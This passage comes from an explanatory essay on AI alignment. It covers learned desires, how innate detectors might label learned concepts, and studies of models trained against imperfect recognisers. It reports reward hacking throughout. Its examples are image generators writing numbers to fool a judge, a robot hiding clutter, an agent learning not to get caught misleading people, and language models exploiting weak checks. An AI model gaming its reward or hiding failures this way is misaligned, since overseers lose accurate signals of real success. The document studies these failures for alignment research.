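
Freezing the reward does little harm over a few hundred training steps, because the world and the model's concepts hardly change in that time. The problem is harder for a machine that keeps learning for years, and Byrnes now considers this the main difficulty with his plan.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* distinguishes learning that updates a person's world-model, such as hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, from learning that updates their desires, such as trying a new hobby and enjoying it. The longer an agent's desires keep updating, the more closely they fit the reward function, including its errors. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. If the updates stop early, the agent is under-sculpted, and its desires depend on what it happened to learn first and on concepts that may later change. The mediocre plan and Wentworth's retargeting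 are both at the under-sculpted extreme, because the designers insert a desire and then prevent most further change.

Designers could stop training at the right moment, as statisticians stop fitting a model before it starts to learn the noise in the data, if the agent learned the intended desire first and the errors later. Byrnes doubts that it would learn them in that order. An agent would probably learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed only when they notice they have been misled.

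*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) presents the problem as a dilemma. If the agent keeps learning from labels, it will eventually meet situations where the labels are wrong and learn their errors. If it stops learning from them, its concepts will still change as it learns about the world, and its old values will no longer mean what they did.

Suppose the tidying robot's owner installs a storage wall that hides anything the robot pushes into it. The room then looks tidy, but everything inside the wall is jumbled and the owner can't find her keys. The recogniser wasn't trained on rooms with such a wall, so it classifies the room as tidy and the robot gets a reward of 1.

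If the robot is still updating its values, it learns to use the wall. For example, its value for sorting things properly might be 0.7, and its value for pushing everything into the wall might start at 0.2. Each time it tries the wall, the second value moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. After ten tries it reaches 0.72, which is higher than the value for sorting, so the robot stops sorting.

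The robot doesn't learn this error if its updates stopped before the wall arrived. But in all its training rooms, the floor was clear exactly when the owner could find their belongings. Suppose the robot gives weight w to a clear floor and 1 − w to findable belongings. Whatever w is, every tidy training room scores 1 and every untidy one scores 0. The room with the jumbled wall scores w, so the robot's judgment of it depends on a number that training didn't determine. The robot's concepts may also change. If it comes to think of the owner's things as entries in the wall's inventory, "put away" may come to mean "listed in the inventory". Its old value will then lead it to list things, whether or not anyone can find them.

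Byrnes found both outcomes unacceptable, and noticed that he kept rejecting one plan because of the first and the next because of the second. He then observed that people face the same dilemma, and would even if nobody could build such machines. He tentatively chooses to let the machine keep updating, as people do. To delay some of the shifts, he would have it work on its own alignment before anyone introduced radical new technology. He also hopes it would use foresight to protect its values, as people do when they avoid cigarettes so as not to become addicted. A robot that already cared about the owner's keys, and could foresee how the wall's rewards would change it, might leave the wall alone. This wouldn't prevent every shift, because he believes hard thinking about philosophy can change an agent's concepts without any new technology.

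With this choice, he moves away from his 2023 plan. He had already written in *My AGI safety research* (2025) that he disliked how the plan clashed with continuous learning and changing concepts, and that a machine motivated this way would be unlike any agent that has ever existed.

### Can a machine extend a moral concept?

Stopping the updates would be less risky if machines could extend concepts such as "human flourishing" to new cases as people would. Byrnes thinks this looks easier than it is because, as Yudkowsky also argued, people don't notice the moral judgement they use when they extend such concepts. A machine would have only its learned associations, and might make mistakes that people would find obvious.

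Several commenters replied that language models already do fairly well. One wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus can reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral situations, and that they would rather have a being with its morality rule the world than a randomly chosen person. Another guessed that Claude 4 Opus would come closer to Byrnes's own considered judgements than most people would. The commenters also questioned using humans as the standard, arguing that for most of history people who saw slavery every day did not object to it, and that an ancient Egyptian would probably think poorly of present-day morality.

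Byrnes conceded that he might have been thinking about the illusion in the wrong way. He agreed that current language models are basically fine, and credited their training in imitating human writing. He expects reinforcement learning to matter more as models become more powerful, and he expects later machines to stop learning by imitation altogether. He also doubts that the models' answers about strange futures are a real test, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

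The commenters have the better evidence about existing models, and Byrnes's worry depends largely on a kind of machine that nobody has built. But their evidence, like Barnett's from GPT-4, doesn't cover an agent that searches for bad plans the model would rate as good. Prasad and colleagues' experiment comes closer to this case, but it lasted only 360 steps and concerned factual claims, which a web search can check.

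## The view that simple built-in detectors can label learned concepts

The researchers who trained Gemma against probes built the probes after the model had formed its concepts, and used a larger model to supply the labels. Evolution could do neither. A genome exists before the brain learns anything, so it can't specify where in the brain the concept "mother" or "friend" will end up. Yet goslings follow their mothers, and people feel jealousy, affection and dread about things they first had to learn about. Researchers call this the symbol grounding problem, the question of how an unlabelled learned concept comes to be connected with the thing it stands for. Some think evolution solved it with crude built-in detectors, and that designers could do the same.

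### What a genome can reach

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner (2022) compares evolution with engineers who want an AI to value trees. The engineers might write a utility function that counts the trees in the AI's world-model, but they have to write it before training, when nobody can tell which parts of the network will represent trees, or how. Similarly, Turner thinks a genome can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, because the cortex, the outer part of the brain that probably holds the world-model, probably starts with random connections. He thinks the same is true of many other thoughts, including those about one's family, cheating on a partner, and whether a story is real.

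Unlike learned concepts, raw signals from the eye arrive at predictable places in the brain. A genome could therefore wire a detector for cute faces to the nerves that carry those signals and have it release reward.

A circuit could find a learned concept by checking a fixed location if everyone's concepts settled in roughly the same places. Turner objects that the brains of people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit that checked where sighted people represent the concept of a person would check the wrong place in these brains, yet people born blind still care about others.

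He concluded that at least one of three things must be true: the genome solved the problem and engineers can too, it solved the problem in a way engineers can't copy, or it can't directly reach most of the concepts that matter in human thought. He favoured the last. He put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting kinds of thought at 4%, then 8%, then 3%.

A later reviewer of Turner's post objected that control circuits evolved long before the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body. The reviewer argued that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the old fear circuits, so the cortex is already connected to them. Turner asked for evidence that this extends to abstract concepts.

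Another commenter proposed that the genome only has to roughly indicate a concept. For example, it could encode ten rough pictures of trees and, once the brain had developed, attach a response to whichever neuron fired most strongly for them. Ten pictures couldn't define the boundary of "tree", but the brain would already have learned it. Turner thought that schemes like this sound plausible but usually fail in practice.

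### Proxy matching

Jacob Cannell believes that evolution uses such a scheme all the time. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he calls it correlation-guided proxy matching. For a newly hatched chick, it would work like this:

1. An old part of the chick's brain contains a detector for something like a large, persistent, moving thing nearby.
2. Newer parts learn to recognise whatever is in the chick's surroundings, including the hen, with no indication of which things matter.
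3. For a short period the hen is usually what sets off the detector, so the detector's output matches the learned concept of the hen better than it matches any other. The urge to follow attaches to that concept.
4. The learned concept then takes over from the detector, and the chick follows its own mother and not just any large moving thing.

The detector has to work only briefly and in normal surroundings. (In abnormal ones, a chick can imprint on a person or a glider.)

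A built-in detector can also make many mistakes and still label the right concept. Suppose a learner has 1,000 pictures, 200 of them of cats, and a detector that fires on 80% of the cats and 10% of everything else. The detector fires 240 times, and a third of those are mistakes. But the learner only has to choose, from the concepts it already has, the one that agrees best with the detector. "Cat" agrees on 880 pictures. If 100 of the pictures show dogs, "dog" agrees on only about 680.

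Mistakes with a pattern do more harm than random ones. If 60 of the 80 false positives are foxes, and the pictures contain no other foxes, then "cat or fox" matches the detector's labels on 940 pictures, 60 more than "cat" does. Cannell discussed a similar example and suspected that noisy labels aren't enough unless the learner also strongly prefers categories that fit its own model of what the world contains. The scheme therefore depends on something like the natural abstraction hypothesis, since it works best when the learner already has a concept for "cat" but not for "cat or fox".

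Cannell thinks detectors can build on one another. For jealousy, one set would first attach attraction to a particular person. Others would respond to gaze, smiles, laughter and touch, and together they would identify the thought that this person is attracted to someone else. Turner remained doubtful. He couldn't think of a detector that would reliably identify "someone is cheating me". He also pointed out that imprinting relies on sensory signals, which a genome can access anyway.

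Part of this dispute is about what counts as reaching a concept. Both men accept that the genome can specify sensory detectors and that these can influence what an animal comes to care about. An indirect route is good enough for a designer if the response ends up attached to the right concept.

Cannell wants an AI to learn what increases other people's power to achieve their goals, and then to attach its utility function to that learned model. Concern for other people's power would gradually replace the AI's pursuit of its own power. He would test such designs in closed simulated worlds whose inhabitants know nothing about computers. Someone still has to write the first detector. He suggests copying the ones that respond to faces and voices, or using interpretability tools to find the relevant circuits in one trained agent and building them into the next.

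### Labels from the brainstem

In a related but more detailed account, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, builds the world-model from scratch. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits specified by the genome and supplies training signals to the learning part. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but neglected such signals, and that evolution probably built many specialised ones.

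In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, making a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. Some pattern of activity in his cortex represents the remark, and an innate circuit has to react to that pattern. His genome can't have wired those particular neurons to the circuit, because it contains nothing about Rita. Saying that the brain learns the connection is an incomplete explanation, because learning needs a signal that marks answers as right or wrong, and something has to compute that signal.

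*Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes his solution, a small learning circuit he calls a short-term predictor. Its inputs come from the world-model and carry no labels. Its training signal comes from a brainstem detector, for example one that responds to things that scuttle like spiders. Its output goes to a fixed place in the steering part. The genome can therefore specify what trains the predictor and where its output goes without specifying which inputs will come to mean "spider". With experience, the predictor also responds to the word "spider", or to a warning that there is one behind you. The detector remains crude, and may fire at a centipede or miss a spider that sits still.

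Byrnes's sketch of imprinting in geese uses the same parts. From 13 to 16 hours after hatching, a simple visual detector trains a predictor on whatever looks roughly like a mother. The predictor then stops learning, and its output measures how well the gosling's view matches what it saw in those hours. The steering part can use that output to reward the gosling for staying close. Byrnes considers this plausible but doesn't claim to know the biology well.

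In a discussion with Cannell, Byrnes argued that the detector and the predictor are probably in different parts of the brain. Nothing trains the detector, so it needs inputs with fixed meanings and has no use for adjustable connections. A predictor benefits from many adjustable connections and can cope with scrambled inputs. Cannell thought the detector must lose influence as the animal grows up, or adults would keep making its mistakes, but Byrnes treated this loss of influence as optional.

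The label also has to arrive while the animal is thinking about the right thing. According to Byrnes, the detector that registers a spider also turns the eyes and attention towards it, so the spider dominates the person's thoughts. One critic objected that a person who sees a spider on an old exercise bike will also attend to the bike, and so should come to fear exercise bikes. Byrnes partly accepted this. The bike, the basement and the dim light each become weak evidence of danger, perhaps too weak to notice. Seeing spiders on five bikes in five places would make the fear of bikes noticeable, and seeing many bikes without spiders would remove it. The method therefore needs varied experience, which the network in the story about tanks and cloudy days didn't have.

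No sensory detector responds directly to what another person feels. The May 2026 revision of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests that the brain reuses a predictor it has trained on its owner's feelings. This predictor learns which concepts go with, say, a racing heart, but only while the person is attending to their own body. Byrnes compares it to the probes that researchers use on artificial networks. When brainstem detectors register another person's face or voice, attention turns briefly from the body to that person, so any concept of a feeling that is active then is probably about them. The predictor doesn't learn during this time but still produces an output, which a gate passes to the steering part as an estimate of how the other person feels.

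The pause in learning matters because someone reading about a furious hero has the concept of rage active while their body reacts with only slight anger. If the predictor learned from such moments, it would gradually lose the connection between the concept and the feeling.

Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the role of attention, and much less confident about particular social instincts. He hasn't identified the cells involved. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which he thinks is possible within years, would help test the account.

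### Why the response must spread before the reward

Predictors of this kind do something an ordinary value function can't. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares seeing a big spider with having good reason to believe one is nearby but out of sight. Both situations are dangerous, but a genome can build a detector only for the first.

Suppose seeing a spider brings a reward of −10, and someone who sees one shuts their eyes. Believing that a spider is near is similar to seeing one, so the value function might at first rate this situation at −6. But no penalty arrives while their eyes are shut, because the detector has nothing to respond to. If each such episode moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 0, it reaches about −0.7 after 20 episodes, and the person has learned that shutting their eyes avoids the penalty.

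In Byrnes's account, the response spreads from sight to belief before the brain issues the reward. The predictor responds to the belief and so produces a real penalty of, say, −6. The value function therefore has nothing to unlearn, however often this happens. He calls this generalisation upstream of the reward, unlike downstream generalisation, which fades.

The predictor doesn't unlearn the fear either, because the steering part can treat its output as correct when no detector has fired. This makes the prediction partly self-fulfilling, so a mistaken fear could last until something else corrects it. In Byrnes's sketch of a small child's fear of strangers, for example, the child stays frightened for a while, nothing bad happens, the stranger produces a toy, and other circuits signal that it is safe to relax. The predictor learns from that signal.

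Pushing the mess under the bed is the tidying robot's equivalent of shutting its eyes. If a predictor reads the robot's world-model and issues the penalty itself, the robot continues to be penalized for hidden clutter as long as it remembers it. This would narrow the camera gap considerably. But the predictor mustn't learn from a clutter detector while the clutter is hidden, because the detector's label would then be "no clutter". Deciding when the predictor should learn brings back the dilemma about when to stop updating.

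### Finding letters without labels

In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2025) built a working system for a much simpler case. They ask how a designer could build a concept into a network without knowing what form the network's inputs will take. Their opening example is a beaver raised by people from infancy, which built a "dam" out of household items in their home although nobody had taught it to. If its genome had tied dam-building to particular signals from the eye, the instinct would presumably fail when someone rerouted those signals.

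In their test, a network receives a long series of pictures, each standing for a letter in English Wikipedia text without spaces or punctuation. The pictures are handwritten letters in mixed upper and lower case, with the pixels rearranged so the network can't rely on knowledge of how images work. Nobody tells it which letter a picture shows, or whether two pictures show the same letter. After training on about 2 million pictures, it has to detect the word "fnord", which characters in the *Illuminatus!* novels fear innately. In a harder version, photographs of objects replace the handwriting: apples stand for *a*, aquarium fish for *b*, beds for *f*.

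Grouping similar pictures doesn't work, because a handwritten *a* is often closer to an *o* than a crossed *z* is to an uncrossed one. A standard clustering method got only 29% of the letters right, even with its clusters matched to letters in the most favourable way. Letter frequencies aren't enough either, since *h* and *l* each make up about 3.67% of the text.

Pickett and colleagues therefore built in a table of how often each letter follows another. For example, *h* follows *t* about 14% of the time. They made the table by counting letter pairs in Wikipedia text, and it never changes during training.

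The network makes two estimates for each picture. The first comes from looking at it: *e*ᵢⱼ is the probability that picture *i* shows letter *j*. The second ignores the picture and uses the one before it:

dᵢⱼ = Σₓ P(j | x) · eᵢ₋₁,ₓ

Here P(j | x) is the table's probability that letter *j* follows letter *x*. Training then minimises

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ · eᵢⱼ / Σₖ eₖⱼ ]

where B is the number of pictures in the batch and *k* runs over all of them.

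The quantity in square brackets is the chance of picking picture *i* by drawing a letter at random according to the second estimate, then drawing a picture at random from those the network assigns to that letter. The network is trained to raise this chance. If a batch of 10,000 pictures contains 367 *h*'s, the network recognises every letter, and the second estimate gives *h* a probability of 0.14 after a *t*, then the chance of picking a particular *h* after a *t* is 0.14/367, or about 0.00038. That is nearly four times the 0.0001 chance of drawing it at random from the whole batch. If the network swapped *h* and *l*, the chance would drop, because *l* rarely follows *t*. If it gave the same answer for every picture, the chance would be no better than that of a random draw from the whole batch.

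Most training runs got stuck on a wrong assignment of pictures to letters, so the researchers trained 64 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss, which can be measured without labels. The networks tended to find common letters first. But in the best run with photographs, the network found *h* well before the more common *o*, probably because the pair *th* is so frequent.

| Task | Handwriting | Photographs | Chance |
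|---|---|---|---|
| Detect "fnord" | 99.9% | 85.5% | 50% |
| Detect other strings (average of 2,000) | 99.1% | 83.7% | 50% |
| Name the letter for one picture | 82.1% | 23–24% | 3.8% |
| Name the letter, after training with labels | 82.3% | 33.4% | 3.8% |

With handwriting, the same small network did hardly better when trained with labels than without them. Networks given only the frequency of each letter named between 3.8% and 4.7% of the letters correctly, so nearly all of the success came from the table of pairs. Detecting a word is easier than naming a letter because several uncertain letter identifications together provide strong evidence, and longer strings were generally easier to detect.

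This is good evidence that built-in knowledge can find a concept whose location nobody knew in advance. Pickett and colleagues used relations between concepts and no sensory detector, so their method also suggests an answer to Turner's argument about blindness. Relations between people, voices and food are much the same whichever senses someone uses to learn them.

The test was easy, however. "Fnord" made up half of the test strings, and the researchers used that proportion to set the detector's threshold. The word almost never appears in ordinary text, so even an error rate of 0.1% would produce far more false alarms than detections unless the threshold was much stricter. The table and the test text also came from the same source, and the method assumes that such statistics stay the same after the designers finish their work.

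The experiment also didn't include an agent or a reward. The researchers suggest attaching a reward to the detector next, perhaps to make a robot that innately wants to pick up trash. They doubt the robot would take "trash" to mean dogs and "pick up" to mean throw away, because it would then have nothing sensible to match with "leash" or "wag", but they haven't tested this. A table of pairs for 30,000 words would also need 900 million entries. A language model might replace the table, but it would have to accept probabilities as input instead of definite words.

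### Imprinting through curiosity

Some behaviour that looks innate may not need a built-in detector. In *Imprinting in Autonomous Artificial Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2023) trained simulated agents to learn from raw pixels using reinforcement learning and a reward for curiosity. Agents raised together in the same environment began to imprint. The researchers concluded that general learning mechanisms are enough for core social behaviours of this kind.

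That weakens imprinting as evidence for proxy matching, since we can't tell from the behaviour alone whether a chick has a mother detector. Biologists have had a similar argument about pecking. Konrad Lorenz held that chicks are born with the tendency to peck, but Daniel Lehrman cited research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Turner lowered his estimate to 3% partly because he read about this dispute.

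But a mechanism that is sufficient in a simulation may not be the one animals use, and real chicks could have both curiosity and a detector. Curiosity is also a built-in reward, though a very general one. It gives a designer little control over what the agent becomes attached to, beyond the choice of surroundings. For example, a curious robot raised in a flat might become attached to the cat that lives there. A designer who wants the robot to care about tidy rooms has to specify that in advance, and even a crude clutter detector provides a way to do so.

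## Does training against a recogniser find its errors?

A crude clutter detector may be good enough to label a concept. But if it also supplies the reward, the robot gets as much reward when the detector mistakes a messy room for a tidy one as when the room is tidy. Hibbard thinks a more accurate recogniser should leave the robot little to exploit. If the counting argument is right, however, some mistakes will always remain, and a strong enough agent will find them. How much they matter depends partly on how often the agent actually succeeds before training.

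### When real success is rare

Suppose an untrained robot tidies the room once in 1,000 tries, and the recogniser passes every tidy room but also 1% of untidy ones. In 100,000 tries, the robot succeeds 100 times and fails 99,900 times, and the recogniser passes 999 of the failures. Only 100 of the 1,099 rewarded tries, about 9%, are real successes.

Designers often add a penalty to keep the trained policy close to the original one. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original policy produces behaviour y, and r(y) the reward for it. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old. The best policy by this standard is

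π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one behaviour by the formula for another gives

π(y) / π(y′) = [π₀(y) / π₀(y′)] · exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β)

If both behaviours earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so the odds of a real success against a false positive stay at 100 to 999, however weak the penalty is.

| Penalty strength β | Tries that earn the reward | Tries that really succeed |
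|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 5.7% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 9.1% |

Training has made real success about 90 times as common but can't raise it above 9.1%, though someone who watched only the reward would think the robot had nearly mastered the task. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise the 9.1% limit to 91%. Starting with a robot that already succeeds half the time would raise it to 99%, even with the original recogniser.

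If a robot never completes its task, every reward it receives is a mistake. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes such a case, in which the robot's predicted reward still rose during training.

The calculation assumes that the recogniser makes the same mistake every time it is given the same behaviour. If it instead passed each failure with a probability of 1%, a failure would earn an average reward of 0.01 and a success would earn 1. With β = 0.1, about 95% of attempts would actually succeed. Repeated mistakes are more realistic, since Kelly and colleagues found that nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors repeat.

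### When real training departs from the formula

The formula describes an ideal end point. Real training takes small steps, often with little or no penalty, and each step changes weights that the network uses for every problem. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied the effect with a network small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer.

The network had to solve 64 multiplication problems, such as 7 × 8, by writing two digits. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Li and colleagues kept the number of accepted wrong answers constant but varied how many problems shared the same one.

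Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong, and the formula predicts that this share stays the same. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training cut the share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, though single runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times as high, wrong answers rose by 60 percentage points on average when all problems had the same one, but still became rarer when each problem had its own. At even higher rates, wrong answers became more common in both cases.

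Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem also makes it more likely on others, because the network uses the same weights for every problem. Training on problems where the checker rejects that answer makes it less likely again, and this effect is stronger the more often the network gives the answer on those problems. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems with the same wrong answer no longer mattered.

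A tidying robot might earn its reward in every flat by pushing clutter under the bed, so training in each flat would reinforce the habit. A trick that works only in front of one flat's striped wallpaper would fail everywhere else, and the robot might stop using it.

It therefore matters which mistakes designers repair. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted mistakes. Removing the mistake that worked on every problem gave up to 38 percentage points more true accuracy than removing the scattered ones. A stronger penalty isn't always a good substitute. When the wrong answers were separate, setting β to 0.3 brought the network back to the formula's prediction, but true accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The experiment was very small, and the researchers planted the mistakes themselves. Nobody has measured whether the same pattern predicts what large models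 exploit.

### How large the errors can be

With a graded score, the size of the rare errors matters too. The score is U = V + X, where V is the real value and X is the recogniser's error. If the distribution of X has thin tails, as a bell curve does, errors become exponentially rarer as they get larger. If it has heavy tails, as the distribution of gains and losses on financial markets does, large errors are more common than any exponential decline would allow.

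Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether the penalty works can depend on this difference. If V and X both have thin tails, X is independent of V, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise real value without limit. If X has heavy tails, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score while staying almost identical to the original policy and producing no more real value.

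Suppose an agent nearly always follows its original policy, but with probability 10/t picks something that scores above t. This adds at least about 10 to its average score. The penalty depends on how rare such scores were under the original policy.

| Score t | How often the agent seeks it | Divergence if the original chance was 1/t³ | Divergence if the original chance was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
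| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10 |

When the errors are heavy-tailed, the agent can get the same gain with less and less effort by seeking larger errors less often, but doing this hardly changes the effort needed when the tail is thin.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models for language, whose scores on sampled text mostly looked thin-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. Producing the highest-scoring result 1% of the time would have required 13.35 units of divergence and raised the average score by only 0.026. With an ordinary penalty on divergence, such errors wouldn't be worth seeking, though a better search might find worse ones.

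Thin-tailed errors can still be a problem if they depend on the real value. Suppose a recogniser scores very tidy and very messy rooms exactly but makes large random errors on ordinary rooms. Even if those errors average zero, the highest scores will mostly go to ordinary rooms whose errors happened to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence between error and real value explains why Gao and colleagues had earlier seen real quality fall as they optimised against small reward models.

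Limiting the score to a fixed range rules out errors of unlimited size. A yes-or-no category reward therefore avoids the disaster that heavy-tailed errors can cause, but the robot can still get stuck at 9%.

### Writing the number instead of drawing it

Image generators are a useful test because the picture is the finished product. The recogniser receives all of it, so its judgement can be the whole reward.

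*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion to follow its prompts more closely. The vision-language model LLaVA described each picture, and another program scored how well the description matched the prompt. The pictures became much more faithful to their prompts, and the improvement carried over to animals and activities that weren't in training. Before training, the generator had never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike". The formula would leave that prompt at zero, but the generator improved on it by learning from related prompts, because shared weights can spread real successes as well as mistakes.

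When the prompts asked for a particular number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number in the picture instead of drawing that many. One picture had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The writing influenced LLaVA's assessment of what the picture showed, so the generator still got its reward.

Most pictures also became more like cartoons, although nobody had asked for cartoons. Black and colleagues suggested that LLaVA might recognise simple cartoons more easily, or that the generator had mostly seen animals doing such things in cartoons. The change would be an exploit only if the first explanation is correct.

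### Four rewards, one shared weakness

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator called Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPS, which predicts which pictures people will prefer.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the things in the prompt.
- ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.
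- HPS and Grounding DINO combined.

Training with Grounding DINO or ORM raised the score used as the reward, but lowered separate scores for human preference and visual quality. The pictures became simpler and centred on single objects. Training with HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and with the smaller generator, scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made the improvement steadier, but the colours were still unrealistic.

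All four rewards also led to pictures with structural faults, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out whether reward models penalised these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair had the same prompt, but only one contained obvious faults. A tie counts as half right in the table, so guessing would give 50%.

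| Reward model | Preferred the sound picture | Tie | Preferred the faulty picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

ImageReward was the best existing model in the comparison, to which Hong and colleagues added their own, ArtifactReward. They gave a vision-language model about 200 labelled pictures and a short question about unrealistic artifacts, then used a program to rewrite the question so that the model's answers matched the labels better. The final version mentions irregular lighting and blending errors, and excludes deliberate surrealism. The reward is the probability the model gives to "no" when asked whether the picture has artifacts.

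The researchers added this reward to each of the others and trained again. The next table shows realism scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o on the WISE benchmark for generators with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
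| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward improved realism every time but sometimes lowered the aesthetic score. With HPS and the smaller generator, for example, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.547.

The table also shows that training did not always make the pictures worse. Every reward made the smaller generator's pictures more realistic, even without ArtifactReward. The larger generator started out better, and its pictures became less realistic with HPS alone and with Grounding DINO alone. A flawed reward may help a weak generator and harm a good one.

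The shared faults are weaker evidence of exploitation than the written numbers are. A detector that gives the same score to a straight racket and a bent one doesn't reward bending, so the faults may have spread because nothing discouraged them. Other faults could raise the reward directly. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of one family of training methods, describes how too much randomness in producing a picture leaves noise that reward models may score as fine texture.

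ArtifactReward shows that designers can fix a blind spot with little effort once they know about it. But it still ranked the faulty picture higher in 39 of 202 pairs, and longer training might exploit those mistakes. GPT-4o is also a recogniser, so its realism scores can't replace human judgement.

### Penalties for known exploits

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, found particular exploits and then built detectors for them. They worked mainly with FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, and trained a preference model on about 5 million human votes. When they used only that model as the reward, its score kept rising while picture quality levelled off and then fell.

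The researchers therefore added yes-or-no checklists covering whether the picture contained what the prompt requested and, for strict prompts, whether it had unwanted additions. They then examined 205 failures of the resulting generator. It often added unrequested, garbled text or made photorealistic pictures when the prompt called for another style.

Garbled text is visible in a single picture. Too much photorealism is harder to judge from one picture, so the photorealism detector compares the new picture with one the original generator made from the same prompt. A separate check turns this detector off when the prompt asks for a photograph.

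A reward for passing these detectors could itself become something to exploit. Ban and colleagues avoided this by using the detectors only to cancel positive preference scores. If z is the preference score relative to the average and v is 1 when a detector fires and 0 otherwise, the new score is

z − v · max(z, 0)

A picture with a score of 1.5 and garbled text gets 0. A picture with a score of −0.5 keeps that score whether or not its text is garbled, and pictures without garbled text get no bonus. With this rule, the trained generator beat the original in 63.5% of comparisons judged by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the researchers instead added the detectors' output to the reward, the trained generator won 52.6% of comparisons.

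The generator trained without exploit detectors already had a win rate of 64.2%, so the detectors didn't improve overall quality, but they shifted the generator's strengths towards cleaner text and closer adherence to prompts. Averaging the two generators' learned changes gave a win rate of 66.0%.

In blind comparisons by people on the Arena website, the averaged version scored 1,202 and the original scored 1,133. This is good evidence that training against a recogniser can produce real improvement. More data for the preference model also helped. The win rate was 53.7% with a preference model trained on about 10,000 votes and 64.2% with the full version. Both results favour Hibbard's view. However, the researchers chose the best of five checkpoints from each run, which helps avoid the later decline, and they ran each experiment only once.

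### Larger models and better checks

A larger model could be better at finding a recogniser's mistakes, but it could also be better at the task. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters that had to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones.

The simplest reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusal. The second, which was better, also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a keyword check for visual evidence and a penalty for invented details. A much larger model judged how often the trained models exploited each reward.

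| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the response | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Form and answer keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Form, answer and visual keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models exploited every reward less, as expected from the arithmetic if they were more likely to give good answers before training. But after training with the simplest reward, even the largest model's responses were worse than before in 54.9% of cases.

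The visual check made results worse at every size, because a model could satisfy it by mentioning objects without using the picture properly. When Yao and colleagues used a vision-language model to check the evidence on a separate chart task, exploitation fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They concluded that extra visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. This is plausible, but the two tests used different tasks as well as different checks.

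Exploitation was also more common among responses whose reward had risen during training than among responses in general. This suggests that training creates new failures, but it isn't the proof Yao and colleagues took it to be, because the earlier response to the same question may already have been an exploit.

### Which mistakes an agent learns to use

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect automatic checkers, most for mathematics and code. They concluded that the kind of mistake a checker makes matters more than how often it makes one. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, but if a mistake depends on something the agent controls, such as a word in its answer, the agent can learn to trigger it.

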